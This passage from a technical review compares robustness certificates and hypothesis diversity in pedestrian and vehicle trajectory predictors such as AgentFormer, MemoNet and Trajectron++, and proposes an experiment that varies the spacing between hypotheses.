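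AgentFormer and MemoNet may each have small radii for a reason other than diversity. AgentFormer may just be less accurate on this pedestrian. In *TrajPAC*, Zhang and colleagues tested the same person and found an input for AgentFormer, with no coordinate off by more than 3 cm, for which even the best of 20 draws had an ADE above 1 m. Over the three pedestrians tested in that scene, AgentFormer's average best-of-20 ADE was 0.30 m, about twice that of the other predictors.

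MemoNet had the lowest error of the four in that scene, at 0.14 m, so its best hypotheses were close to the truth on clean inputs. This makes diversity a more plausible cause of its small radii. But input noise also reduces MemoNet's accuracy more than that of the other three, and the certificate used noise with σ = 0.3 m. Its draws may have been far from the truth because the noise made them less accurate, not because they described alternative behaviours.

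The results for Trajectron++ and MID limit how diverse their predictions could have been. At s = 2 m, at least 99% of the draws for a typical noisy copy had an ADE below 2 m, so any two of those draws were less than 4 m apart on average over the path (own calculation). The pedestrian may have had few plausible options, in which case even a good predictor need not spread its hypotheses. The ranking could differ for a pedestrian at a street corner, who may have more plausible paths.

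The distances between the 1,000 draws for each copy would help separate these explanations. If MemoNet's draws lie close together but far from the truth, the problem is noise, whereas if they lie far apart around the truth, the problem is diversity. Zhang and colleagues do not report these distances, or whether AgentFormer's draws came from its diversity sampler (own argument).

### Measuring diversity and robustness together

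No published study appears to have varied the distance between trajectory hypotheses at a fixed K and measured a certificate for each setting. The closest work is the clustered smoothing of Figueiredo and colleagues, which gives a guarantee and measures how much of a predictor's diversity remains after smoothing.

Figueiredo and colleagues' drone experiments compare states with one option and states with several. They counted a state as having several options if the less likely of two actions had a weight of at least 20% and the actions were at least 1.5 units apart. In those states, the Wasserstein distance from the original controller averaged 2.49 for the trimmed mean and 1.49 for the clustered controller. In states with a single option, the two methods performed about equally well. When they attacked the drone's observations, the clustered controller also maintained its performance under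 larger attacks than the original controller or the trimmed mean did.

The certified probability seems to fall faster with the radius for the clustered controller than for the trimmed mean. Preserving several options therefore seems to weaken the guarantee, though the two probabilities refer to different regions. The trimmed mean's stronger guarantee can be useless, because the region it certifies may surround an average action that steers the drone into an obstacle.

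In this method, having more options loosens the bound. Moving two well-separated groups further apart does not change it, because the theorem uses only the probability of each region. Some separation helps, because the method needs a separate box for each group, which may not be possible when groups overlap (own argument).

On motion-capture data, *SimpliHuMoN* (2026) found that each of six hypotheses was the best about equally often, and took this as evidence that they cover distinct outcomes. But six almost identical hypotheses with small random differences would give the same result, so the finding doesn't show that the hypotheses are far apart, only that the predictor uses all of them (own argument).

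*MeanFuser* (2026), which plans a car's own path, measures diversity from the area the car would occupy on each candidate trajectory. At every time step, it divides the area common to all K candidates by the area they cover together. Diversity is one minus the average of this ratio. The paper combines this with a planning score, so that trajectories that diverge through error do not improve a model's result. The measure reaches its maximum once any two candidates stop overlapping. For five hypotheses of a pedestrian half a metre wide, that happens at a spacing of 0.125 m, so the measure would be the same for the useful spacing of 1.6 m and the excessive 3 m (own calculation).

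Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, examine instead whether the predictions include the right interaction, such as which of two vehicles goes first. Some forecasts from the four predictors they tested contained only the most likely interaction. In some cases, the correct one was still missing just before it became inevitable. Covering the right interaction is more relevant to safety than distance between paths alone, because 20 widely spaced paths can all depend on the other driver yielding. The study did not perturb the inputs. Applying its measures to noisy copies of the inputs would show how often noise removes an interaction from the set, and the smoothing lemma could turn that frequency into a certificate (own suggestion).

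An experiment could test the effect of spread directly by training the same predictor several times with the minimum distance from *Agent-Centric Social Trajectory Prediction*, varying that margin while keeping K fixed. Every version would then be certified with the same σ, s and number of noisy copies. If the spacing example holds, the best-prediction radius should rise and then fall as the margin grows, while the all-predictions radius should fall throughout. The average output box should change little for versions with stable numbering. The experiment could also record whether real perturbations move the hypotheses together or apart, which determines how much spread is worth having (own suggestion).
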